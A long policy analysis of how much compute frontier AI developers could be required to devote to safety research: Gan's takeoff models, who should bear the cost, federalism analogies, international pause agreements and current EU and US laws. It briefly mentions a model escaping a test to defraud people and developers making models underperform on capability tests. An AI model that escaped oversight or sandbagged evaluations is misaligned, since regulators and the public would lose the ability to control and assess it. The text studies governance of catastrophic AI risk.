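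| Loss of service during takeoff | Constant safety share | Risk with a constant share | Risk with early spending |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 5% | 75% | |
| 11.5% | 14.8% | 57.7% | 51.0% |
| 34.5% | about 31% | 40.9% | 36.0% |
| 69.1% | about 46% | 31.2% | 30.0% |

These risks are much higher than the 16 percent risk that remained under minimum shares in Gan's comparison of six rules. Those rules could delay models by a year, while here customers pay for everything and capability research continues at full speed.

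### Spending early

The last column of the table shows what happens if the developer does most of its extra safety research early. In a simple version, safety gets 25.8 percent of compute until models are 30 percent of the way up Gan's capability scale, which takes about 12 of the 18 months, and 5 percent after that. This lowers the risk to 52.1 percent, with the same loss to customers as a constant 14.77 percent share. A twelve-step schedule that starts with more than a third of compute in safety and falls to 5 percent by the midpoint of the scale lowers the risk to 51.0 percent.

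Early safety research does more good because it reduces the danger from every later model. Customers also lose less service for each percentage point of compute spent on it, because the developer has fewer chips and weaker models at that stage.

The AI Futures Project's floor rises over time instead, to give auditors and companies time to make the arrangement work. Gan assumes that the regulator can already see and enforce every share. Both could be right if the government raised the floor before the takeoff period began and let it fall later.

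Still, few regulators would want to follow the simple schedule exactly, because in month 12 the developer would cut its safety chips by four fifths, just before its most dangerous models arrived. The schedule works in the model because early knowledge keeps its full value and the danger ends with the takeoff period. If stronger models made safety research much more productive, it would make sense to wait. Under Gan's other assumptions, productivity would have to rise more than threefold during the takeoff period for the best safety share to rise relative to the customers' share.

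### When capability research should pay

The extra chips could also come from capability research, which delays stronger models. Gan assumes that the pace of research rises with the square root of its compute. Compute doubles every six months, so research capacity doubles every twelve. At full speed, the capacity that the developer has accumulated by month 18 is, in suitable units,

2^(18/12) − 1 ≈ 1.83.

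If the developer halves its research share, its capacity at any date is lower by a factor of √2. It finishes when 2^(*t*/12) − 1 reaches 1.83 × √2, or about 2.59, which happens at *t* = 22.1 months. Halving capability research therefore delays completion by only 4.1 months. Without growth in compute, the delay would be 7.5 months.

A small delay gives safety researchers more time before each new model. Starting from the 14.77 percent share, moving one more percentage point of compute from capability research to safety delays completion by about three days. This shift reduces the total hazard 25 percent more than taking the point from customers would.

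Customers still lose some service when the compute for safety comes from capability research. They get better models later, and they wait longer for the chips that research will no longer need after the takeoff period. If all those chips could serve customers immediately, customers would lose 68 percent more service when a point of compute came from research than when it came directly from them. Getting 25 percent more safety does not justify that extra loss, so the compute should come from customers. If the chips were unsuitable for serving customers, customers would lose 6 percent less service when the point came from research, so it should come from there. The two options are equally good if customers would get 63.5 percent of all compute after the takeoff period.

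The case for taking the chips from research is stronger if research starts with a larger share of compute, because losing one percentage point then slows it less. With 65 percent of compute in research, Gan finds that the chips should come from research even if customers could use every chip it released. The same is true if the regulator asks for a sacrifice of more than about 30 percent of the service during takeoff, because customers then have so little compute left that each further chip matters a great deal to them.

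The number also depends on how quickly the value of extra compute to customers falls as they get more of it. Gan cites estimates of how demand for AI output responds to price, which imply that this value falls much faster than in the model. This favours taking chips from research. However, these are short-run estimates, and customers may find more uses for cheap AI over time.

Anthropic's accounts point towards research, because its research share in the first half of 2026 was probably above Gan's tipping point of 64 percent. Anthropic says that demand for its compute has historically exceeded supply, and describes itself as "first and foremost a research lab". Apparently, it could sell more service but prefers to keep the chips for research.

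Gan infers that Anthropic values those chips above the revenue they would earn from customers. Part of that value comes from staying ahead of rivals, which benefits Anthropic but not necessarily anyone else. A regulator that also cared about the risk of catastrophe would therefore take chips from research before taking more from customers, who already want more than they can get. But this conclusion could change quickly. At least 62 percent of Anthropic's compute spending in 2025 went to something other than paying customers, and that figure is just below the level at which the conclusion would change.

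The choice makes little difference for the developer in the main case. When it spends early and customers lose no more than 11.5 percent, permission to cut capability research lowers the risk by less than one percentage point. If it starts with 65 percent of its compute in research and the released chips cannot serve customers, the same permission lowers the risk by 8.5 points. A regulator should care much more about the source of the chips for a company like Anthropic than for one that already gives half its compute to customers.

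### What could change the answer

The 75 percent risk is an assumption. The AI Futures Project offered it "for the sake of example" and described itself as highly uncertain. If the risk at full speed is instead 25 percent, the 14.77 percent safety share lowers it to about 16 percent, and early spending lowers it to about 14 percent. The conclusion about who should pay stays the same, because it depends on the proportion by which each option reduces the risk. Either way, the remaining risk is enormous by the standards of other industries. The AI Futures Project points out that US aviation rules allow at most a one-in-a-billion chance of catastrophic failure per flight hour.

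If safety research is only a quarter as productive as in the main case, a safety share of 14.5 percent lowers the risk from 97.9 to 96.8 percent. This is still the best constant share that Gan finds within the limit on customers' losses, so a regulator could choose the best number available and barely reduce the risk.

Spillover from safety research to capability research has the largest effect on the best safety share. If a fifth of safety compute also advances capabilities, raising the safety share from 5 to 14.5 percent speeds up capability research slightly, and the takeoff period in Gan's model ends about six days earlier. Customers get the finished models sooner, which makes up for part of the service they lost. A regulator that knew this could ask for a higher safety share. Across a dozen variations of the model, the outcome is 7 to 11 points worse when the regulator doesn't know about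 spillover, and at most 1.1 points worse when it doesn't know the other properties of safety research.

The model also has only one developer, which has no aims of its own, and it represents competition only through the 12-month limit on delay. In Gan's separate model of a race, developers under a safety floor did more capability research and devoted less to serving customers. To get the results in the table, a regulator would have to hold capability research at 50 percent as well as set a safety floor.

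### One share for all, rising shares or fixed amounts

Gan's analysis includes only one developer, so it cannot show how a rule should treat companies of different sizes. The simplest choice is to set the same percentage for every company. The AI Futures Project sees an advantage in compute rules that apply equally to all frontier companies, because a government cannot use them to punish a company it dislikes. A regulator could also set a percentage that rises with a company's size or its models' capability, or require a fixed number of chips.

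Suppose three developers have 1,000,000, 200,000 and 20,000 chips. The table shows how many each would have to use for safety under three rules.

| | 1,000,000 chips | 200,000 chips | 20,000 chips |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 percent for everyone | 100,000 (10%) | 20,000 (10%) | 2,000 (10%) |
| 5 percent of the first 100,000 chips, 15 percent of the rest | 140,000 (14%) | 20,000 (10%) | 1,000 (5%) |
| 20,000 chips each | 20,000 (2%) | 20,000 (10%) | 20,000 (100%) |

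The fixed amount favours the largest developer and would put the smallest out of business. It has some logic, since testing a model for dangerous capabilities takes about the same number of chips whoever built it. But a regulator could require the tests instead of a fixed amount.

A fixed amount also favours companies that grow quickly. Like OpenAI's 2023 pledge, it shrinks as a share of their compute, falling from 10 percent to 1.25 percent over 18 months if their number of chips doubles every six months. By Gan's formula, learning in safety research would then be a quarter slower than at a constant 5 percent. The formula assumes that learning depends on safety's share of compute. If it depends on the number of chips instead, as in one of Gan's alternative cases, learning continues at its original speed under a fixed amount.

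A percentage that rises with a developer's size favours small developers and newcomers. It suits a country that worries about a few companies dominating the industry, but size is a poor guide to danger. Google uses many of its chips for purposes other than frontier AI, while a much smaller company could build an equally dangerous model. Large companies would also be tempted to split their chips among affiliates, so the rule would have to count all the chips in a corporate group together.

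Among the three rules in the table, a uniform percentage is easier on the largest developer than the rising percentage, and easier on the smallest than the fixed amount. It also favours any company that already meets it, because that company can carry on as before while its rivals have to reallocate chips.

A percentage that rises with capability follows the danger more closely than a fixed one. Bengio and colleagues want rules that tighten automatically when AI reaches certain capability milestones and relax if progress slows. The rules would focus on the few most powerful systems and spare small, predictable models. Gan likewise suggests shares could change at a milestone that outsiders can observe.

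This version favours developers behind the frontier, which can keep catching up at the lower percentage. That could be dangerous because, in the race model by Armstrong and colleagues, a leader takes more risks when it sees a rival close behind, and a safety floor would not cover every precaution the leader might drop. The leader would also gain by making its models do badly on the tests.

A government could avoid helping the followers by raising the percentage for every frontier developer as soon as one of them reached a milestone. The followers would then have to give up chips because of a danger that only the leader had created so far. They might object, but they would also have more safety research to draw on when they reached the same milestone.

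## Deciding at which level the number is set

Raising the safety share for every frontier developer at once requires a body with authority over all of them, such as a national government or a group of governments. A state, a private certifier or each developer could also set the number at a lower level. People close to a company know more about what suits it, but people further away have more reason to take into account the harm it might do to others.

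### One number for two developers

The economist Wallace Oates made the standard case for local choice in *Fiscal Federalism* (1972). His decentralisation theorem applies to public services, such as parks, that benefit only the people of one district and cost the same whether a local or central government provides them. According to the theorem, people are at least as well off when each district provides the amount best for its own residents as under any single amount for all districts. They are usually better off, because districts differ.

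The theorem assumes that a central government must treat all districts alike and that there are no spillovers, which are benefits or harms that cross district borders. Safety work at an AI company has large spillovers, so a regulator has to weigh the loss from ignoring them against the loss from treating different companies alike.

Two developers might have socially best safety shares of 10 and 30 percent of compute, perhaps because the second builds more dangerous models. Suppose the loss from a wrong share is the square of the error in percentage points. A central rule that fixes both shares at 20 percent is off by 10 points for each developer, so the total loss is 200. If the developers choose for themselves, each accounts for its own circumstances but stops *g* points short of its best share because it ignores the harm to outsiders. The total loss is then 2*g*², so the central rule is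 better when *g* is more than 10, half the difference between the two best shares.

A floor is more forgiving than a fixed share because a developer may exceed it. The table gives the total loss for three values of *g*. A developer that would like to go below zero stays at zero.

| | *g* = 5 | *g* = 12 | *g* = 18 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each developer chooses | 50 | 244 | 424 |
| Both shares fixed at 20 percent | 200 | 200 | 200 |
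| Floor of 20 percent | 125 | 200 | 200 |
| Floor of 10 percent | 25 | 144 | 324 |

The floor of 10 percent always beats leaving the choice to the developers. It corrects the first developer's choice completely and leaves the second free to use what it knows. To set it, a government needs to know only the share that suits the developer with the least need for safety work. This floor is the best of the four options until *g* reaches about 14. When developers neglect outsiders more than that, the government has to set a higher floor and accept that it will ask too much of the first developer.

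*g* could be very large. In Gan's race model, three competing developers each put 50 percent of their compute into capability research, although 0.06 percent would be best for the three together. Even if the real error is only 10 points, the developers' best shares would have to differ by more than 20 points before their own choices worked better than a well-chosen common number.

A government can also set the wrong number. If it fixes both shares at 30 percent, the loss doubles to 400, and the central rule is better only when *g* is more than about 17. Nobody has measured how much safety work is enough, so an error of this size is plausible.

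Oates's argument is of little use to American states, because a frontier developer runs one pool of chips for customers everywhere. If California required the company to spend 10 percent of its total compute on safety and New York required 15, the company would have to spend 15 percent, and New York would in effect have set the number for the whole country. If each state's rule covered only the chips inside its borders, the company could move its training runs to a state without such a rule.

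### Tying one's own hands, alone or together

Oates's theorem compares a uniform amount with good local choices. But developers, like governments, may give in to temptation and choose badly even by their own standards. Amador, Werning and Angeletos (2006) worked out the best spending limit for a government that expects to be tempted and will know things that no rule can anticipate. *Fiscal Rules and Discretion in a World Economy* (Halac and Yared 2015; final version in the *American Economic Review*, 2018) puts many such governments into one world market and compares limits that countries choose separately with one that they choose together.

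In the model, each government learns how valuable spending is this year, a number *θ* that nobody else can see. It then divides its resources between spending *g* now and assets *x* for later. Beforehand, it would judge the result by

*θ* × *U*(*g*) + *W*(*x*),

where *U* is the value of present spending and *W* the value of the assets. When the time comes to decide, it uses

*θ* × *U*(*g*) + *β* × *W*(*x*)

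instead. If *β* is 1, the government has no bias and needs no limit. The further *β* falls below 1, the more it overspends.

A deficit limit leaves governments with a low *θ* free to spend as they like and holds back those above some cutoff *θ*\*. Some of the governments at the limit have a real need to spend more, while others are only giving in to temptation. The best limit for a single country balances the two, which happens when

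(average *θ* above the cutoff) / *θ*\* = 1/*β*.

If *θ* is spread evenly between 0.5 and 1.5 and *β* is 0.8, the cutoff is 1, because the average above 1 is 1.25 and 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. Half of all governments reach the limit. If *β* is 0.5, the cutoff falls to 0.5, so every government reaches the limit and has no freedom left.

Governments in the model borrow from one another, so looser limits increase borrowing and raise the interest rate. A single country is too small to affect the rate, so it ignores this effect when it sets its own limit. An authority that chooses one limit for all countries takes the effect into account for two reasons, one of which favors a tighter limit and the other a looser one.

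A high interest rate hurts the countries that borrow most, which are those with the greatest need. A tighter common limit lowers the rate and helps them. No country knows in advance whether it will be one of them, so all are better off with the tighter limit. This effect dominates when the bias is small, and Halac and Yared find that countries then set a tighter limit jointly than they would alone.

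But a high interest rate also discourages overspending. Countries with a large bias choose very tight limits for themselves, which lowers the rate and makes borrowing more tempting for everyone else. When the bias is large enough, the common limit is therefore looser than the separate ones, and the higher interest rate helps restrain governments.

In one of their examples, *β* is 0.5, *θ* is spread as above, and *U* and *W* are logarithms. Countries that set their own limits all balance their budgets, and the interest rate is zero. If they all dropped their limits, the rate would rise to 89 percent over the period, and every country would be slightly better off in expectation. The equations imply that this gain is worth about 0.3 percent more spending in both periods.

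Some countries can also add a stricter limit to a common one, as Germany did with its constitutional "debt brake", which is tighter than the European Union's rule. In the model, when the bias is large, such restraint lowers the interest rate and leads the other countries to borrow more. Halac and Yared point to 2003 to 2008, when Germany's deficit fell from 4.2 to 0.2 percent of national income and Greece's rose from 7.8 to 10.2 percent. These figures are consistent with the model, but they don't show how much of Greece's borrowing resulted from Germany's restraint.

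### How far the comparison with developers goes

Halac and Yared suggest that their model also fits companies that limit their own investment, with the price of investment goods replacing the interest rate. They do not apply it to AI, so the following comparison is an analogy rather than one of their results.

| Fiscal model | AI developer |
|---|---|
| Spending this year | Compute for capability research now |
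| Assets for later | Safety knowledge that protects later models |
| Bias *β* | The weight managers give to later safety when a rival's release is near |
| Private information *θ* | What only the company knows about the value of its next training run |
| Deficit limit | Ceiling on capability research |
| Interest rate | Price of chips and researchers |

The last row is partly true. A careful developer that trains less leaves more chips on the market, and a less careful one can buy or rent them. xAI has rented a whole data centre to its competitor Anthropic. But the link through chip prices is probably weak, because many other companies also buy AI chips and chip makers can expand supply. In the fiscal model, total resources are fixed.

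The fiscal model omits the most important links between AI developers. A catastrophe at one company would harm all the others, and each company's speed puts pressure on its rivals. In the model, one country's debt affects other countries only through the interest rate. Halac and Yared acknowledge that joint rules may differ if debt also spreads crises from country to country.

When one government borrows more, the interest rate rises, which discourages the others from borrowing. Rivalry between AI developers has the opposite effect, because when one speeds up, the others have more reason to do the same. The argument for a looser common rule is therefore weak for AI. Shared danger and rivalry are both reasons for a tighter rule, however large or small the developers' bias.

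The analogy also fails if developers choose the common rule themselves. In the model, the central authority represents every government, and each government cares about its own citizens. Developers setting a common limit would count the harm they do to one another but not the harm to the public, so their agreement could be much stricter than separate promises and still be too loose.

### The case against a central number

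A central number also has drawbacks that the two-developer example leaves out. A mistake in it affects every developer at once. With several numbers in force, regulators could compare the results. Anyone who wants to bend a central rule, whether a company or a politician, also needs to influence only one office.

*A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) makes this case most fully. Ball expects regulators to defer to the companies they oversee, because the companies know much more about the technology. But he worries more about lobbying by others with a stake in AI. Lawyers, doctors, universities and media companies may all lose business to it, and a central regulator would give them a single place to press for rules that slow it down. They might, for example, ask that a licensed professional review any AI output that competes with professional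 work. Ball thinks elected legislatures should settle such conflicts openly, instead of leaving them to a supposedly technical agency.

Ball also doubts that a government agency could do the job, because agencies adopt new technology slowly and overseeing AI will probably require using AI. Congress may not pay for the work even when both parties support it. His example is the Bureau of Industry and Security, which enforces US export controls on AI chips with too little money and outdated computer systems. He concedes that the American and British AI safety institutes have hired well.

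He proposes that the government license several private bodies to certify developers. A developer could choose whether to join and which body to use. Developers that joined and met a higher standard of care would get protection from lawsuits over customers' misuse of their models, but would remain liable for other harms, such as those from a model that escaped from a test and defrauded people. The private bodies would compete on cost, technical standards and methods of checking.

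Some of Ball's objections apply less to a spending rule than to a general AI regulator. A body that sets one safety percentage for every frontier developer cannot use that percentage to make lawyers review AI output. It could still come under pressure to raise the percentage to slow AI down, or to widen the definition of safety work until the rule has no effect. Ball's point about capacity also applies. For example, the proposed CAISI evaluations would not hold back any developer if the agency lacked the staff to finish them on time.

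Voluntary certification does not fit the spillover problem well, because the developers that neglect outsiders most have the most to gain by staying out. The government could attract them with stronger legal protection, but that would remove some of their reason to be careful. Ball's protection covers only misuse by customers, so it would do less to weaken a developer's incentive to prevent a loss of control.

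Competition between certifiers can also push the number down. If one certifier requires 5 percent of compute for safety and another requires 10, and both offer the same legal protection, a developer that wants to save chips will choose the first. Ball includes safeguards against this race to the bottom. For a spending rule, the obvious safeguard is a minimum that every certifier has to enforce, but that minimum would again be a central number, though perhaps a low one.

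If jurisdictions set different numbers, regulators could compare how much existing work companies relabel as safety work, how often auditors disagree, and whether safety teams have useful experiments to run on the extra chips. They could not learn whether 10 percent prevents catastrophes better than 5, because catastrophes are too rare, and one at any company would harm people everywhere. A low common minimum with different requirements above it would allow these comparisons and still limit the worst neglect.

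### When a foreign rival keeps racing

A national rule is central for the developers inside the country but local on a world scale. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds a foreign follower to the earlier models' 18-month takeoff scenario. The follower is six months behind the leading country and gets about four fifths of its initial progress by copying the leader's advances.

If the leader stops, the follower has less and less left to copy, so it needs more than six months to catch up. Let *a* be the speed of the follower's own research, *G* the gap in capability, and *δ* the fraction of the gap that copying closes each month. The follower catches up after

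ln(1 + *δG*/*a*)/*δ*

months. If copying starts out four times as fast as its own research, this is about twice the original lead, or 12 months.

The leading country can therefore slow down, but only to a point. If its developers cut capability research to 0.06 percent, the best share without a foreign rival, the follower would overtake them after about 14 months. They need a share of at least 0.85 percent to stay ahead until they finish. If safety research stays at 5 percent, risk is lowest with 2.5 percent for capability research.

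Some domestic rules reduce the danger at home but increase it for the world. The table gives the probability of a catastrophe anywhere while the follower races. The first column of results assumes that the danger from both countries ends when either one completes the takeoff period, for instance because it uses its AI to prevent a disaster elsewhere. The second assumes that both countries continue until each has completed the period.

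| Rule in the leading country | Danger ends with the first to finish | Both run to completion |
|---|---|---|
| None | 80% | 99% |
| Monthly risk ceiling | 97% | 99% |
| Lag on models used in research | 87% | 97% |
| Twelve-month pause, all chips to customers | 71% | 96% |
| Safety floor of 25%, taken from customers | 57% | 99% |
| 5% for capability research, 25% for safety | 41% | 86% |
| Twelve-month pause with safety research | 29% | 94% |

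The risk ceiling and the lag helped a little in Gan's comparison of six rules, which included no foreign rival. But they slow development late, when models are most dangerous, which gives the follower time to reach the same level while learning about safety at half the leader's rate. Under the ceiling, the follower's contribution to total risk rises from 13 to 47 percentage points. Minimum shares avoid most of this problem because they spread the delay over the whole period.

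The second column is much less encouraging for any national rule. If the leader's success doesn't stop the follower, the risk depends almost entirely on how safe the follower is. Gan finds that the minimum shares from that comparison, with 7.7 percent for capability research, then leave a 90 percent risk. If the follower learned about safety as fast as the leader usually does, the risk would be 51 percent. If it kept its slower program but adopted half of the leader's safety progress, the risk would be 35 percent. A leading country that cannot control its rival's speed can therefore still reduce the danger by sharing safety research.

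### Why compute growth shortens an agreement

Two countries that restrain themselves together avoid the problem of the racing follower, but each has to worry that the other will secretly continue. Gan models this as a game with invented payoffs. Each country gets 2.5 if both pause and 1.0 if both race. If one secretly advances and the other doesn't respond in time, the first gets 3.2 and the second gets 0.6. If the second finds out in time, it restarts its program and both get 1.0.

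Let *q* be the chance of a timely discovery. Cheating doesn't pay if

3.2 × (1 − *q*) + 1.0 × *q* ≤ 2.5,

which requires *q* to be at least 32 percent. Discovery is timely if it comes before the follower has caught up with the paused leader. The shorter that window, the more inspection it takes to reach 32 percent. Each country gains 1.5 from a pause compared with a race, so it will not pay more than that for inspections. At the assumed price, this amount buys enough inspection only if the window is at least 6.9 months.

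The window, which is the time the follower would need to catch up, shrinks during the pause even if both sides comply. Both countries keep adding chips for customers and safety research, and a secret program that starts later can use more of them. With compute doubling every six months, the window is 12 months at the start of the pause, 8.6 months after a year and 5.7 months after two years. It falls below 6.9 months in month 19. After that, at least one country would have to pay more for inspections than the agreement is worth to it.

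Other assumptions change this date a great deal.

| Change to the main case | Last month in which the agreement can hold |
|---|---|
| None | 18.9 |
| Inspections cost half as much | 31.8 |
| Inspections cost twice as much | Never |
| Compute doubles every three months | 10.9 |
| Restarting takes two months | 10.9 |
| Follower matches the leader's safety research | 25.5 |
| Follower has as much compute as the leader | Never |

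Gan says no evidence guides the values countries place on survival and control, so the dates are not forecasts. If the game used the takeoff scenario's 75 percent risk instead of its own milder risks, the agreement could hold only from about month 6 to month 10. Before month 6, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would rather keep waiting than respond to a violation, and the follower would know this.

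The AI Futures Project's Plan A has the United States and China pause from 2035 to 2040, about three times as long as the main case allows. The two governments could extend the agreement with cheaper inspections, shared safety work, or limits on the number of chips each side owns. In Gan's equations the window shrinks only because compute grows, so freezing both countries' chip stocks at the start would hold it steady at somewhat more than 12 months. A rule that sets shares of compute but lets the total grow would still let the window shrink.

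### Proposed international ceilings

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute has published the most detailed proposal for an international ceiling. Its researchers expect AI far beyond human ability to cause human extinction if companies build it with anything like today's methods. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, by Scher, Abecassis and colleagues, proposes that the United States and China lead a coalition that bans training runs above 10²⁴ operations. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ would need approval and monitoring, and smaller ones would be unrestricted. The ban would start at a hundredth of the size at which SB 1047 would have begun to apply. It would have stopped some existing models, including the Chinese model DeepSeek-R1, which took about 4 × 10²⁴ operations to train.

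Scher and colleagues chose a low ceiling because nobody knows how much training produces a dangerous model, and because they think a ceiling set too high would do far more harm than one set too low. Existing models could stay in use, but the halt might last decades, until researchers had worked out how to align very advanced AI with human goals.

To enforce the ceiling, the coalition would find existing chips, track new ones and ban groups of more than 16 H100 equivalents outside monitored sites. At 10¹⁵ operations per second each, 16 chips need about two years to perform 10²⁴ operations, so an unmonitored group of that size could not exceed the ceiling quickly. But better algorithms have cut the operations needed for a given capability by a factor of three each year. After three more years at that pace, 16 chips could reach in less than a month the capability that takes them two years today.

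Scher and colleagues would therefore restrict research on AI algorithms as well, which makes the proposal much more intrusive than a compute rule. Inspectors would interview researchers, and governments would use whistleblowers and intelligence agencies to look for forbidden work. The proposal relies on few people having the necessary skills, probably thousands or tens of thousands.

Such powers could serve an authoritarian government well. Scher and colleagues accept this but argue that the present course is worse, because a company that built a controllable superintelligence might give unmatched power to between one and ten people. They suggest multilateral control, narrow legal powers and transparency as safeguards. Their argument is persuasive only to someone who thinks superintelligence is likely without an agreement. Anyone who doubts that would be accepting the certain harm of surveillance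 to prevent an unlikely concentration of power. The agreement's executive council would also start with only two members, so Ball's worry about a single point of influence applies especially strongly.

A global ceiling also needs a way to change. In *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, Finke (2026) reviewed past treaties on nuclear and biological weapons, naval forces and the environment, and found none that specified when it would have fulfilled its purpose and would end. He recommends a fixed first period, during which a new organisation would work out the conditions for raising the ceiling. A fixed period is easy to verify, but companies that expected it to end on time could stockpile chips and prepare their next training runs.

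Finke would also let a country withdraw in extraordinary circumstances after four months' notice. He has in mind a country outside the agreement that suddenly acquires enough chips to rival the signatories. The fastest-built frontier data centre so far took about four months, so the signatories could be free to respond by the time the outsider was ready to train. If the outsider already had a data centre, it could start training at once, and the signatories would have to wait four months or break the agreement.

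## Who sets and enforces rules for AI developers today

No international limit on training is in force. As of December 2026, the main laws for frontier developers come from the European Union and the U.S. states of California, New York and Illinois. Six companies have also signed a voluntary accord with the White House. The table also includes two California bills, SB 813 and AB 1405, as their sponsors proposed them in 2025.

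| | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can punish | Required safety spending or compute split |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, general-purpose models | EU lawmakers, with details in a code of practice | European Commission, through its AI Office | European Commission | None |
| EU AI Act, most other AI systems | EU lawmakers, with details in technical standards | National authorities | National authorities | None |
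| California SB 53 | Each developer, on topics the law lists | No compulsory outside audit; developers report incidents to the state | Attorney general | None |
| New York RAISE Act, from January 2027 | Each developer, on topics the law lists | A state office; no compulsory outside audit | Attorney general | None |
| Illinois SB 315 | Each developer, on topics the law lists | Outside auditors | The state | None |
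| California SB 813, as proposed | Private bodies chosen by the state | The same private bodies | The private body can withdraw a developer's certificate | None |
| California AB 1405, as proposed | The state, for auditors only | A state register of AI auditors | No penalty for developers | None |
| White House accord | The signatories together | Internal controls and independent auditors | Nobody | None |

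### The European division of powers

The EU's AI Act divides enforcement between the European Commission and national authorities by type of product. A general-purpose model can end up in thousands of products in every member country, so the Commission alone supervises the company that built it. The Commission can demand documents, test the model, order changes, and fine the company up to 3 percent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. National authorities supervise most other AI systems, such as software that screens job applicants. If a Spanish company builds such software on an OpenAI model and sells it, a Spanish authority supervises the software and the Commission supervises the model.

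The EU sets and enforces the rules for frontier developers centrally. Rules that are set centrally but enforced by national authorities mostly affect companies further down the supply chain.

The Act presumes that a model poses a systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the usual American threshold. The Commission can also designate smaller models as posing a systemic risk. CSIS concludes that the EU's rules cover more models, risks and kinds of harm than any American state law. Developers of covered models must assess and reduce the risks, but the Act lets them decide how much money and compute to use.

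### The state laws

All three state laws require developers to write a safety framework explaining how they will identify and reduce the risk of severe harm. Developers must also publish the framework, which often has parts removed, and assess their models. CSIS found these duties in all nine of the state, European and industry frameworks it compared. None of the duties requires developers to spend a set amount on safety or devote a set share of compute to it.

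The laws differ mainly on reporting and audits. New York gives developers 72 hours to report a serious incident, while California's deadline depends on how severe the incident is. Legislators in both states removed a requirement for outside evaluation from earlier drafts. The final versions only require a developer to disclose whether it used an outside evaluator, while Illinois kept the evaluation requirement.

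CSIS observes that the most burdensome state proposals failed and that those that became law mostly match what the industry already does. None of the newer bills in California, Illinois, Michigan or New York includes the compulsory shutdown mechanism from SB 1047, the California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024. This is discouraging for anyone who wants a state to adopt a safety floor. A floor could take thousands of chips away from a developer's products, whereas an audit takes some fees and staff time, and two of the three states would not require even an audit.

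The two California proposals concern private oversight. Under SB 813, which resembles Ball's plan for private certifiers, a developer could volunteer for certification and would gain some legal protection in return. AB 1405 would create a public register of AI auditors and a way to report their misconduct, but would place no requirements on developers. A state with a spending rule would need a similar system, because someone has to decide who is fit to classify a company's compute.

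### The accord and informal federal power

The White House accord has no legal force. A company that misled the public about its compliance might face a deception claim under ordinary consumer law, but it could openly leave the accord without penalty.

Federal testing of new models is also formally voluntary. A June 2026 executive order set up a framework in which companies may give the government access to them before release. CAISI, the federal testing centre, has agreements with Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft, OpenAI and xAI, according to CSIS.

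In practice the government has gone further, using export controls on 12 June to block access by non-US citizens to two Anthropic models, Mythos and Fable. The advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI) claims in *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* that the administration is regularly preventing releases "based on unspecified criteria". If that is right, the strongest power over American developers has no published standard, so a company cannot know beforehand how much safety work would satisfy the government.

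### What compute and spending decide

Many of these laws and bills use thresholds for compute and money to define who has to comply. SB 53 applies to developers that train a model with more than 10²⁶ operations, and its heavier duties apply to those that also have yearly revenue above $500 million. A failed Utah bill used the same thresholds. Federal proposals add thresholds for spending.

The most detailed proposal is the *FRONTIER Act*, which Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in the U.S. House of Representatives in July 2026. It sorts developers into three tiers, and developers in each tier must also meet the duties of the tiers below. The financial conditions cover the previous 36 months.

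| Tier | Condition | Main duties |
|---|---|---|
| Frontier developer | Has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10²⁶ operations | Publish a report on each new model; report serious incidents within 72 hours |
| Large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion in AI development spending | Publish and follow a safety framework; have a yearly outside audit; register |
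| Very large frontier developer | Also has revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion in AI development spending | Hire a federally licensed verifier, which reports at least every six months |

Anthropic would meet the top tier's spending condition quickly. At its spending rate in the first half of 2026, its compute for training, research and internal use would cost more than $10 billion in roughly ten months, even without counting salaries.

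The bill's definition of development spending combines training, fine-tuning, security and evaluation, so money spent testing a model for dangerous behaviour counts the same as money spent making it more capable. That is adequate for deciding which developers are big enough to regulate, but it would not work for setting a minimum for safety spending, because the two kinds of spending would have to be counted separately.

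A new under secretary of commerce for AI security could raise the bill's compute threshold of 10²⁶ operations but not lower it. As algorithms improve, companies will be able to match today's frontier models with far fewer operations, and the bill would not cover those new models. ARI proposes letting the regulator adjust the threshold as it becomes a worse measure, and eventually replace it with a test of what models can do.

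### Could a number enter by another route?

The FRONTIER Act would not require any amount of safety spending, but a large developer could bind itself to one in its published framework, because the Act would require it to follow that framework. If OpenAI had included its 2023 pledge of 20 percent of compute, an outside auditor would have had to check every year whether the company was keeping it, and the attorney general could have sued for a breach. OpenAI could still have dropped the pledge by changing the framework and publishing a justification within 30 days, but it would have had to do so publicly, which was not required in 2024.

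The under secretary would also set minimum requirements for these frameworks. The FRONTIER Act lists nine subjects the frameworks must address, including risk thresholds, cybersecurity and internal governance, but not budgets. The list is only a minimum, so an ambitious official might try to add a safety share, but the Office of Rep. Lori Trahan's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) describes the rulemaking power as narrow, and developers would probably challenge the addition in court. Congress could avoid the dispute by adding a safety share to the list. The bill's audits and fines would then apply to it, though someone would still have to define safety work.

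The emergency order is the closest thing in the bill to a limit on compute. If the secretary of commerce found that a model posed an imminent catastrophic risk, he could suspend all or part of its development. A provisional order would last up to 45 days and a final one 90, and renewal would require a new finding. An order could stop a training run, but it would apply only to named models and others derived from them, so the developer could immediately move the chips to an unrelated model.

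A much stricter bill by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar would ban superintelligence and pause advanced AI development until a federal agency existed to protect the public, according to Crowell & Moring's *Priorities And Prospects For AI Legislation In The New Congress* (2026). The pause would amount to a compute ceiling of zero on whatever work the bill covered. The bill would not set a share for safety either.

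The enacted laws cover developers based on compute and company size, while development spending is a criterion mainly in the federal proposals. None of them specifies how a covered developer must divide its budget or its chips.

### Who would set and enforce a federal rule

The federal proposals differ in how much they leave to the companies. Anthropic's proposal for legislators, the Frontier Model Transparency Framework, leaves the most. It would apply only to the largest developers and would mainly require them to disclose their safety practices. CSIS compared nine frameworks and rated this one among the two lightest. CSIS was also surprised that it had no requirements to protect model weights, the numbers a thief would need to copy a model.

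| | Who sets the standard | Who checks | Who can punish | State laws |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic's framework | The developer | Mainly the public, from disclosures | Depends on the legislature that adopts it | Could itself be a state law |
| FRONTIER Act, July version | The developer, above a federal minimum | Auditors and licensed verifiers that the developer hires | US attorney general; state attorneys general who opt in | Bars new state duties in three areas |
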